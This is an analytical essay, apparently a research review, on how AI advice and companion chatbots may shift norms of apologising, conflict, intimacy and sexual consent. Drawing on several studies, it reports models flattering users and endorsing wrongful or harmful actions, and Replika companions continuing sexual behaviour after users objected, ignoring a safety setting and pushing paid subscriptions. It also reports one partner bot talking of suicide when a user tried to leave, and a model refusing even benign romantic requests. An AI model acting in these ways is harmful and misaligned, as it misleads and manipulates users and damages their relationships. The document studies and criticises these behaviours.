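In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested whether a radio programme could change expectations of this kind. The experiment took place in Rwanda about ten years after the genocide and involved 480 people in 12 communities. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a soap opera about two villages in conflict. In the story, a boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. The other communities heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four episodes to each group.

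The programme's lessons about violence and trauma hardly affected what listeners believed. For example, both sets of communities agreed to exactly the same extent that mass violence builds up gradually. But listeners changed their answers to several questions that Paluck classed as about norms. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about their traumas. For someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of *Musekeweya* would have lowered that chance to about 40%.

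*Musekeweya* listeners also behaved differently. At the end of the year, Paluck gave each community a stereo and listened to its members decide who would look after it. In the health communities, someone usually proposed giving it to the local authority and everyone agreed. The *Musekeweya* listeners were more likely to argue, with seven dissenting opinions across their six communities compared with one across the six health communities.

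Paluck concluded that the programme had changed perceived norms but not personal beliefs. The questions don't separate the two very well. The statement that begins "I advise my children", about marrying within the group, describes what the respondent does, and a statement about whether people should speak up invites a personal opinion. One statement, "There is mistrust in my community", was plainly about other people, and both sets of listeners agreed with it about equally. The arguments over the stereo are better evidence of a social change, though they come from only six pairs of communities.

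People heard the programme in groups, so Paluck could not separate its effect from the effect of listening together. Listeners in a group can see who laughs and who objects, and each knows that the others have heard the same thing. Someone alone with a chatbot has neither kind of information. If the effect in Rwanda depended on listening together, the experiment is a reason to doubt that private conversations would have the same effect.

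### Learning from an AI what is normal

A chatbot can change a user's expectations of other people by describing other people. Suppose a woman asks whether it is normal that her husband never says sorry. If the chatbot replies that most couples apologise within a day, she gains an empirical expectation. If it adds that most people would find his silence hurtful, she gains a normative one. If ten million people get similar replies, they may come to expect the same thing without knowing that anyone else has asked.

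Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Bicchieri gives the example of investors who expect a crash, sell their shares, and so cause one. Similarly, people who learn from an AI that hardly anyone apologises any more may stop apologising too, which makes the statement more accurate.

This influence could also do good. A new father may believe that every other father is enjoying himself, because the unhappy ones keep quiet. An assistant that accurately tells him how other fathers feel corrects the false belief that was making him miserable. Whether the influence helps or harms therefore depends largely on how accurately models describe other people, which developers can check against surveys of what couples and parents do.

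*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study of relationship advice by researchers at Google DeepMind, provides direct evidence, though the norms it measured are about AI itself. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries with someone or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no information about the participant, one had summaries of their earlier sessions, and one had a profile drawn from a survey they had filled in.

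Before and after the five days, participants rated how acceptable it is for people to do various things with AI. The table's second column compares these two sets of ratings. The last two columns give the randomised comparisons between each personalised version and the non-personalised version. "No clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Acceptable for people to… | Change over five days (not randomised) | Effect of remembering sessions (randomised) | Effect of survey profile (randomised) |
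|---|---|---|---|
| Share intimate information with AI | +0.74 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Have friendships with AI | +0.47 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Seek emotional support and care from AI | +0.45 | −0.18 | No clear difference |
| Seek advice from AI | +0.17 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The rise is about 0.6 standard deviations for intimate information and about 0.4 for friendship, on the scaling that Akbulut and colleagues use for their other results. Those are big changes for five days, but every participant used an AI, so nobody knows how the ratings would have changed without one. Participants had just been paid to spend a week telling a chatbot about their relationships, and they may have decided that this was acceptable partly because they had done it. Another 108 people dropped out after the first session, and those who disliked the chatbot may have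 been more likely to leave.

The randomised comparisons measure only the added effect of personalisation. Personalisation made no clear difference to views about friendship or intimate information, and it may have made seeking advice from AI seem slightly less acceptable. This last finding is tentative because the researchers did not adjust these results for the number of comparisons they made.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking other people for advice. Comfort fell among users of two versions of the chatbot, but not among users of the version that had the survey profile. Users of that version ended up about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable consulting an expert, such as a therapist, than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so a chatbot's design can apparently affect how willing people are to turn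 to other humans.

None of these results establishes a change in norms as Bicchieri defines them. Participants gave their own view of what is acceptable, which is the kind of belief that predicts behaviour least well. Someone can come to think that having an AI friend is fine, for example, and still never mention theirs at work. To measure norms, researchers would also have to ask participants to estimate how many of their friends have such conversations and how many would approve.

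### When other people see the difference

Some people do talk about their AI friends to large audiences. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where more than 75,000 members discuss their romantic relationships with AI. A newcomer finds that many other people have such relationships and approve of them, and so gains both of Bicchieri's expectations at once. But the norm may not extend beyond the forum, because its members went looking for others like themselves.

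Most effects of AI advice would be harder to see. Suppose people apologise for 70% of the small offences they commit, and one adult in ten takes advice from a model that makes them ten percentage points less likely to apologise. The overall rate falls from 70% to 69%. Someone who witnesses 20 offences a year now sees an average of 13.8 apologies instead of 14, a difference nobody could notice. But if people's expectations follow what they see, the average expectation in the population still falls by one point.

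This fall could then reduce the number of apologies further. Let *k* be the number of points by which a person's own rate of apologising falls when the rate around them falls by one. The total fall, in points, is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

If *k* is 0.5, the total decline is two points. Users apologise 11 points less often than before, and people who have never used an AI apologise one point less often. If *k* is 0.9, the total decline is ten points. If *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the decline continues until hardly anyone apologises, which is the other stable outcome in Bicchieri's game. These figures are invented, and *k* could be close to zero for apologies. It might be negative if people who notice a lack of manners respond by being more polite.

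*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) showed that a group can tip in this way in the laboratory. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, confederates tried to change it. The researchers varied the share of confederates and found that a large enough minority consistently overturned the established norm. The share needed was 25%, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, which contrasts it with the 51% that standard economic theory would require.

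The experiment does not show that AI can overturn a norm of family life once a quarter of adults take its advice. The participants were paid to agree and had no reason to care what they agreed on, so they lost little by switching, whereas people do care whether their husbands apologise. Bicchieri would call what the participants established a convention, because their interests aligned. The confederates were also all committed to the same alternative, but an AI user who has become slightly less inclined to apologise still responds to what other people do.

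Centola and colleagues also used a network in which everyone was connected to everyone else. In ordinary life people mostly see their own family, friends and colleagues, so a norm could collapse in one group and survive in another. The researchers expect the share of people needed to change a norm to depend on the social setting. The experiment's lesson for AI is that a norm can change before most people have turned against it.

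### People who never use AI

A man who has never used a chatbot may be married to a woman who consults one after every quarrel. If it keeps recommending that she pause before replying and begin sentences with "I feel", arguments at home will have new rules. He may come to like these rules and use them with his brother, or he may feel that his wife has started to sound scripted. Either way, AI has influenced how he thinks people argue, even though he will not appear in any company's data about its users.

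AI-drafted apologies, condolences and dating-app flirtation can also reach people who don't use AI. Recipients who suspect AI may stop taking a well-worded apology as a sign of remorse. Those who don't may conclude that people now write long, thoughtful apologies, and then find a friend's "sorry, I was an idiot" inadequate.

In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023), the sociologist Nicholas Christakis argues that AI can change how people respond to and learn from one another, including people who took no part in the original interaction. He calls these effects "social spillovers". His example is a child who hears adults bark orders at a voice assistant and learns to speak to people the same way.

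He also describes several experiments, including one in which 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to something that benefited their whole group. More than 60% did so at first. The researchers then added a few bots, which the participants took for people and which contributed nothing. Eventually the humans stopped cooperating altogether. Cooperative bots, by contrast, made people kinder than usual.

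Another experiment is closer to the case of AI advice, because the effect lasted after the AI was removed. People played repeated games of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and one has to give way. Some had automatic steering or braking that could avoid a collision. These players became less likely to take turns giving way, and they crashed more often when they later drove without assistance. This fits Denton and colleagues' worry that people used to constant affirmation get less practice at compromise.

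Delegating to an AI can also make people behave worse. In dice games run by Iyad Rahwan's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, about 5% of people were dishonest when they reported their own rolls, compared with 88% when they could hand the task to an AI agent that could cheat for them. People who let an AI write to their partner may likewise feel less responsible for the message.

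These experiments make spillovers from AI plausible, but all of them used games. The bots that destroyed cooperation were members of the group, and everyone could see the results of their actions. An assistant that gives private advice affects other people only if the user acts on the advice. A husband can also weigh one odd conversation against years of experience with his wife, while players in a game have only a few rounds to go on.

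### Whether AI companions could hold norms in place

AI might also prevent norms from changing when they should. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if AI companions made up a growing share of people's relationships. People would have less influence on one another, including through friends of friends, and AI would have more. This might reduce the social pressure that makes norms change, and in the extreme case a society's values could stop changing.

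The mechanism fits Bicchieri's account, in which norms depend partly on praise and disapproval. For example, a man whose jokes about women have begun to annoy his daughters and colleagues learns from their irritation that expectations have changed. If he spends his evenings with an AI companion that praises every joke, he feels less of that pressure and may change later or not at all. Researchers could easily miss this, as Gerbner saw with television, because a survey would find his views unchanged.

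But the same insulation could loosen a norm. Knox and colleagues describe companions that always like the user and tolerate abuse. A man used to such a companion meets less disapproval for breaking old rules as well as new ones, so he might become ruder while his neighbours' manners stayed the same. Whether the companion slows or speeds up change depends on which rules his friends and family would otherwise have enforced.

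Companies could also change these relationships suddenly. Lee and colleagues found that people with AI partners experienced new models and safety restrictions as more disruptive than the views of their friends, their online community or the public. For those people, norms may be more likely to shift with each update than to become fixed.

Knox and colleagues also suggest that companions might make people more alike by steering everyone toward common choices, or might agree with each user's peculiarities until people found one another hard to live with. Knox and colleagues doubt that these seemingly opposite effects would simply cancel out. They are probably right, since people in a society can like similar holidays and still disagree widely about who should apologise.

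They present all these claims as hypotheses to test. Freezing seems plausible for people who spend most of their social time with a companion, but much less plausible for the average ChatGPT user, who rarely asks about relationships and hears from colleagues and relatives every day.

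## What experiments show about conflict and close relationships

AI can weaken a norm of apologising only if it first makes some people less inclined to apologise. Several research teams have tested whether it does by having people discuss a quarrel with a chatbot that takes their side. Their results differ, seemingly depending on what the comparison group's chatbot does.

### How readily models take the user's side

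In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and seven had weights that anyone can download.

One test used 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. They endorsed the actions of the person asking 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' rate as 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, for a rate of about 87%.

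Another test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where Reddit's verdict had gone against the poster, so humans sided with the poster in 0% of cases by design. The models did so in 51%. New human judges would probably have sided with some of the posters, although the researchers report that the result holds with other people's judgments as the baseline. The models also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions in another set, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, matches the average of these three results.

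The rates for advice and harmful actions leave out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. For the typical model, only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice counted. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, the researchers asked for only a verdict on the Reddit posts, so that test couldn't detect a reply that consoled the poster and then gently disagreed. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and the rates may not apply to current models in real use. But models from many developers leaned the same way, as the second premise of the argument requires.

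### Imagined quarrels and real ones

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how this behaviour affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Half read an AI reply that said they were in the right, and half read one that said they were in the wrong. They then rated how right they had been, and how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

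The second experiment, with 801 people, used the same disputes but told half the participants that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows how people who used the sycophantic AI differed from the other group on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
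|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined disputes | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined disputes, human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use because people knew the other person, remembered what had happened and could argue with the AI. The effect on their willingness to repair the relationship was a third as large as it was for people who imagined a dispute. Those people had only read a short description and had no feelings about the other person, so the AI's verdict was much of what they had to judge by. The researchers had also picked disputes for them where an endorsement would be especially misleading.

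The effect was still considerable for one conversation. The published confidence intervals imply effect sizes of about 0.25 for willingness to repair and about 0.6 for the sense of being right. An effect of 0.25 is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile. People's opinion of their own conduct seems to have changed more than their intentions, perhaps because many people will apologise to keep the peace even when they think they did nothing wrong.

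The live chat may understate what happens in serious quarrels, because the researchers chose fairly minor kinds of conflict to avoid distressing anyone. They also screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits, mainly people who couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or making them uncomfortable.

Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a letter to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of letters in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but participants risked nothing by apologising to an imaginary person.

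The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. People's judgments did not clearly differ between warm, chatty replies and neutral, machine-like ones, so a company is unlikely to solve the problem by making its assistant sound colder. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person rather than an AI had written it, but this did not change its effect on their judgments.

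### Three weeks of personal advice

A study of one conversation can't show what happens to people who keep turning to AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their plans before they saw the results.

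When 228 people described a personal problem, they valued understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet a sycophantic AI seemed to provide both. Among 391 people who discussed a problem with an AI, those who used a sycophantic version rated it higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (*d* = 0.73) than those who used a neutral version rated theirs. They didn't rate its information as clearly better.

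Another 592 people talked to one of the two AIs and then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26), which could keep them from hearing the other person's view.

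In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list. By the end, satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people with the sycophantic AI, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral AI (*d* = 0.20). The difference is about what would result if one person in five answered one point lower.

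Participants who used the sycophantic AI also came closer to treating it as an equal alternative to friends and family. They still preferred human advice on average, but by 0.37 points less than those who used the neutral AI (*d* = 0.19). The gap between how well they felt understood by other people and by the AI was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was lower because friends seem less satisfying when a machine is nearly as understanding. Their statistical analysis fits that explanation but can't establish it, since they didn't randomly vary how understood people felt.

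The time people spent with others did not change (*d* = −0.03). The sycophantic AI also had no clear effect on three of the study's four primary outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The fourth was the preference for human advice. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

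Sycophancy also mattered more in the study than it usually would, because the topics concerned possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, where approval could do real harm. Each conversation had at least seven turns, so each participant had at least 84 turns in three weeks. By the earlier estimate, the average ChatGPT user sends one or two messages about relationships in that time. The results therefore apply more to heavy users than to users in general.

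The effects showed little sign of accumulating. The weaker preference for human advice appeared early and then persisted, as it would if each conversation's effect mostly faded before the next. Only participants' feeling that the AI understood them increased over the three weeks, even though the AI remembered nothing between conversations. That feeling also increased with the neutral AI, but less steeply.

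### Why the results about blame differ

To test whether people were less satisfied because a sycophantic AI had turned them against those they quarrelled with, Ibrahim and colleagues had another 1,099 people each have a single conversation with an AI about a conflict. The sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did, or make them worse at seeing the other person's point of view. This is surprising given Cheng and colleagues' results.

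| Study | Sycophantic AI compared with | Result for the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat (800 people) | An AI that disapproved of the user's actions | Users felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, additional study (1,099 people) | A neutral AI | No increase in blame and no loss of perspective-taking |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks (1,364 people in four groups) | A neutral AI | Users were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions but spent as much time with others |

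The most likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment compared an AI that always approves with one that always disapproves. The researchers told the sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and told the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

That gap doesn't show which adviser changed people's minds. The published percentages imply that willingness to repair averaged about 4.4 with the approving AI and 4.9 with the disapproving one. If participants would have scored 4.9 without talking to either, flattery caused the whole gap, but if they would have scored 4.4, criticism caused it by making people more willing to apologise. Both could have contributed, in any proportion, and Ibrahim and colleagues' additional study suggests that criticism caused much of the gap.

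Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral comparison partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Someone who describes shouting at their brother and gets a calm list of options may conclude that the shouting was fine. A comparison with a neutral AI would then understate the effect of approval. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a second AI step to remove any validating language from the neutral replies.

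The two teams also measured different things. A person can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, for instance if they decide that nobody was at fault. The additional study could also have missed a small effect. If its participants split evenly into two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.17. A study with that sensitivity would usually detect an effect as large as the one on willingness to repair in the live chat, but would usually miss one half that size.

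More willingness to repair a relationship isn't always better. Reddit readers had judged the posters at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts in the live chat. The disapproving AI told everyone that they had behaved badly, including people who may have done nothing wrong. Some of the extra willingness to apologise may have come from people who were owed an apology.

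A company that trained its model not to flatter users would probably get something closer to Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI than to one that condemns everybody. The half-point effect in the live chat therefore probably overestimates what that change would achieve.

### Two comparisons without a hostile adviser

Neither comparison shows whether people would be better off talking to an AI or not. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this objection to Cheng and colleagues' experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their own study includes people who didn't chat with an AI. In it, 1,500 people each said which way they were leaning and then made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger.

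The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than without a chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart. A version told to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than no chat did.

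Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the AI and discounted its flattery. The convergence was stronger when the AI stated more objective facts. This is good evidence that a flattering adviser can still moderate people's choices, but it may not apply to quarrels. An AI has a lot of information about investing, but its only information about someone's sister is what the user has told it.

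A trial with real couples' problems is also encouraging. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, randomly assigned 258 people in relationships either to talk to a chatbot about a problem with their partner or to write about a recent disagreement. The writing task included describing the disagreement as a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone. The groups hardly differed, and both improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and communication. The gains lasted at least two weeks.

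The researchers had told Amanda to offer validation and empathy, but also to ask questions and hold back advice for at least ten exchanges. A supportive chatbot therefore needn't do harm, though this one did no better than a pen-and-paper-style exercise. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have happened without any help, as people who sign up during a difficult period often feel better a few weeks later. The trial also excluded anyone who reported domestic violence.

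### Why people choose the flattering version

In Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, were 13% more inclined to use it again, and trusted it more. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Developers train models on similar ratings.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three AIs (sycophantic, neutral and challenging), without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

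This suggests that many people want company or comfort from a flattering assistant and don't mistake its flattery for better advice. They may reasonably prefer flattery after a bad day. If a setting let users pick a more challenging assistant, most would probably keep the flattering one.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The results may be compatible, because the ordinary version already flattered people about as much as the average of 102 other models. People may like that amount of flattery and find more tiresome. They may also want more reassurance about a quarrel with their mother than about a stock-market forecast.

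In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people about flattery reduces its effect. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI, and showed some of them a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the AI slightly less (*d* = −0.18 for trust in its morals). It didn't clearly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, even when it also said that such flattery had harmed people's relationships.

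The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from warnings. The confidence intervals include a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's sense of being right, about a third of the difference in the earlier live chat. Changing the model is still the more promising remedy, because a warning leaves the user to work out which parts of a sympathetic reply to disbelieve.

### Opening up to AI companions

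People who talk to AI companions often do so for months, much longer than any of these experiments lasted. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The study measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging, and 237 participants also shared some of their chats.

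Only 11.8% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot as a "friend", "partner" or similar. People who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, but more intensive use of the app in general was associated with higher well-being.

The link between self-disclosure and well-being also depended on why people used the app. Among people who came for other reasons than companionship, those more willing to reveal personal things had very slightly higher well-being, with a regression coefficient of 0.08. Among people who came mainly for companionship, the coefficient was 0.38 lower, or about −0.30, so those more willing to reveal personal things had lower well-being. By contrast, studies of human relationships usually find that people who open up more tend to have higher well-being.

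Stanford University (2026) announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but the study can't show that confiding made them feel worse. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people once and didn't assign anyone to confide in a chatbot, so unhappy people may have had more to confide. The shared chats make this explanation plausible. Where people revealed a lot, 60.8% of conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot rarely causes them. The pattern is also somewhat fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers identified companionship users from their descriptions of the chatbot instead of their stated main reason for using it.

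An observational study like this can identify who is doing badly and test some predictions. If AI companions made up for a lack of friends, having few friends should be less closely tied to low well-being among people who use them. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. A small social network was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whether or not people used the app mainly for companionship. This is a reason to doubt the most optimistic claims about AI companions, but it isn't evidence that they do harm.

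Following the same people over time gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes surveys taken four months apart, in which loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and that use predicted later loneliness. Each could contribute to the other, but a third factor, such as worsening depression, could also drive both. Break-ups were not associated with more chatbot use.

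Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts by users of Replika, another companion app, with posts by similar groups. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users wrote increasingly about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. The comparison can isolate Replika's effect only if the other groups were going through equally bad times.

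### What nobody has measured

In the experiments on sycophancy, only the person who talked to the AI judged the relationship, so the researchers, like the chatbot, heard one side. These judgments can miss harm. A woman may report that she is as willing as ever to make up with her husband while he finds her colder. Lower satisfaction also isn't always a sign of harm, since she may feel less satisfied with him because she has stopped putting up with bad behaviour.

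Studying both partners is feasible. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of a chatbot that led them through personal questions together. Couples opened up more when the chatbot offered encouragement and choice as well as questions, but only the version that also prompted partners to support each other reliably made them feel closer. With so few couples, the study can't detect small effects. It also tested a chatbot that helped two people talk to each other, whereas an ordinary assistant advises one person about another who isn't there.

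Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and unsent letters, but not actual apologies, and people often fail to do what they intend. A follow-up a week later could ask both people whether anyone had apologised and whether it had helped. An apology may not help much if someone makes it only because a chatbot told them to.

Separations would be the most serious outcome and the hardest to study. Suppose 2% of couples would separate within a year without an AI's advice, and 2.2% would with it. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest of these experiments had 2,610 people in total. Researchers would also have to find out whether the extra separations were mistakes.

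The studies were also short. Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment lasted three weeks, and the experiment that blocked people's access to AI assistants lasted two. Many couples take months to decide to separate, so a three-week study would miss most of the separations that the advice caused or prevented.

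## Sexual consent: what could shift and what has been measured

People's expectations of one another shape sex as well as quarrels. If many people came to expect slightly less asking beforehand, or slightly more persistence after a no, most couples might notice nothing, but some people would have sex they didn't want. Researchers know much less about this than about apologies, and most of the evidence comes from studies of pornography and companion apps.

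### What researchers mean by consent

Willis, Murray and Jozkowski (2021), in *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships*, divide consent into a person's feelings of willingness to have sex, their communication of that willingness through words or actions, and their partner's perception of what those words or actions mean. *Assessing the Within-Person Variability of Internal and External Sexual Consent* treats willingness as specific to a particular act with a particular person in a particular context, so agreeing to sex one day doesn't establish willingness the next.

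*Attitudes Toward Sexual and Digital Consent and Institutional Distrust* explains that norms affect how people interpret signals. For example, many people take a lack of resistance as consent, although Willis and colleagues point out that it doesn't reliably show willingness.

Even established couples misread some signals. Willis and colleagues had partners, mostly students, separately answer questions about the last time they had sex. Across 28 couples, people were right 73% of the time about whether their partner had said directly that they wanted sex, but only 55% of the time about whether their partner had hinted at it verbally. Random guessing with the same share of yes answers would have been right about 56% and 51% of the time, respectively. People can mistake the type of signal and still be right that their partner is willing, and most of these participants reported feeling willing.

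### How people learn what happens next

Sexual script theory, based partly on work by Simon and Gagnon, holds that people learn what usually happens in a sexual encounter and use it as a guide. A script might cover who makes the first move and what to do if the other person hesitates. *I Feel Like a Fraud Who Acts Like a Feminist* describes three levels: a society's ideas about sex, the way people apply them in a particular situation, and a person's own desires. A film in which the hero pursues a woman until she gives in belongs to the first level. A man who asks again after his date says no may be applying that idea at the second level. Whether he finds the chase exciting belongs to the third.

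Burnay, Kepes and Bushman write in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes* that people can learn scripts from experience, from watching others, or just from imagining a series of events. Role-play with an AI involves imagination and some practice, since the user acts and the character responds.

But a person can know a script without using it. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts* describes a model by Wright in which a person acquires a script, a situation brings it to mind, and the person then judges whether it suits the situation. Someone can enjoy a story about a ruthless gangster and still expect a real boyfriend to ask for consent.

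### Companions that never say no

A companion that never refuses or loses interest gives its user no practice at noticing reluctance. *Automating Sexual Injustice* (2026) makes this criticism of "always available" female sex robots. It proposes robots that respond to communication instead of commands, and that have some refusals no user can override. Auditors could test whether a robot or chatbot has such refusals by trying to override them.

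A companion could also teach better habits. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that a robot could model giving and withholding consent, and so encourage users to respond appropriately. For example, an AI partner might say it would rather just talk tonight, then stay affectionate when the user agrees. Some users may get better at saying what they want. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI partners, reports that talking about sex helped some of them recognise desires they had long suppressed.

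Much of what people use doesn't fit the usual picture of a man with a compliant female chatbot. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and found that 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user. Among characters with a stated gender, 87% of descriptions included a man. Power imbalances appeared in 26% of all the descriptions, usually with the character in charge, and violence appeared in 22%.

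Many users may therefore be rehearsing the role of the person being pursued. This could make jealousy seem romantic, but romantic fiction has similar plots, and enjoying them doesn't mean wanting to live them. The descriptions show what a character's creator wanted, which may differ from what happened in the chats. Character.AI allowed users under 18 at the time, so these figures don't reflect only adults' preferences.

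Some companions have ignored refusals from users. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by Replika, taken from Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023. In 22% of the complaints, the chatbot persisted in behaviour that users found inappropriate, often after they had objected. In 11%, a safety measure failed. For example, one user chose the "brother" setting to stop the chatbot flirting, but it still flirted. Another 12% described sexual or romantic advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription.

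These are percentages of complaints, so they don't show how many users had such experiences. Complaints of this kind peaked at just under 3% of reviews in December 2022, when the company let male avatars send erotic selfies. They fell sharply after an Italian regulator intervened and the company restricted sexual role-play. The timing suggests that a few product decisions changed how the chatbot treated many people.

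The complaints are weak evidence of what users learned, because the people who complained had recognised the behaviour as wrong. Users who had come to think persistence was normal would have had less reason to write a review.

More recent companions have caused similar trouble. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said that her AI partner told her not to wear a dress to a party, and talked about suicide when she wanted to break up. Another said that hers made every topic sexual. The first woman left, which might be useful practice for leaving a controlling human partner.

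General assistants have varied in what they allow. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) tested models that are now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 role-play requests, including one about planning a romantic date, while GPT-4o took part in romantic scenes. A blanket refusal probably teaches users little about consent, since they mostly learn what the company permits.

### Advice about a partner's signals

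Advice about sex and romance may reach more people than role-play does. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 39%, or about one in ten American adults, had found AI advice on romantic or sexual problems helpful.

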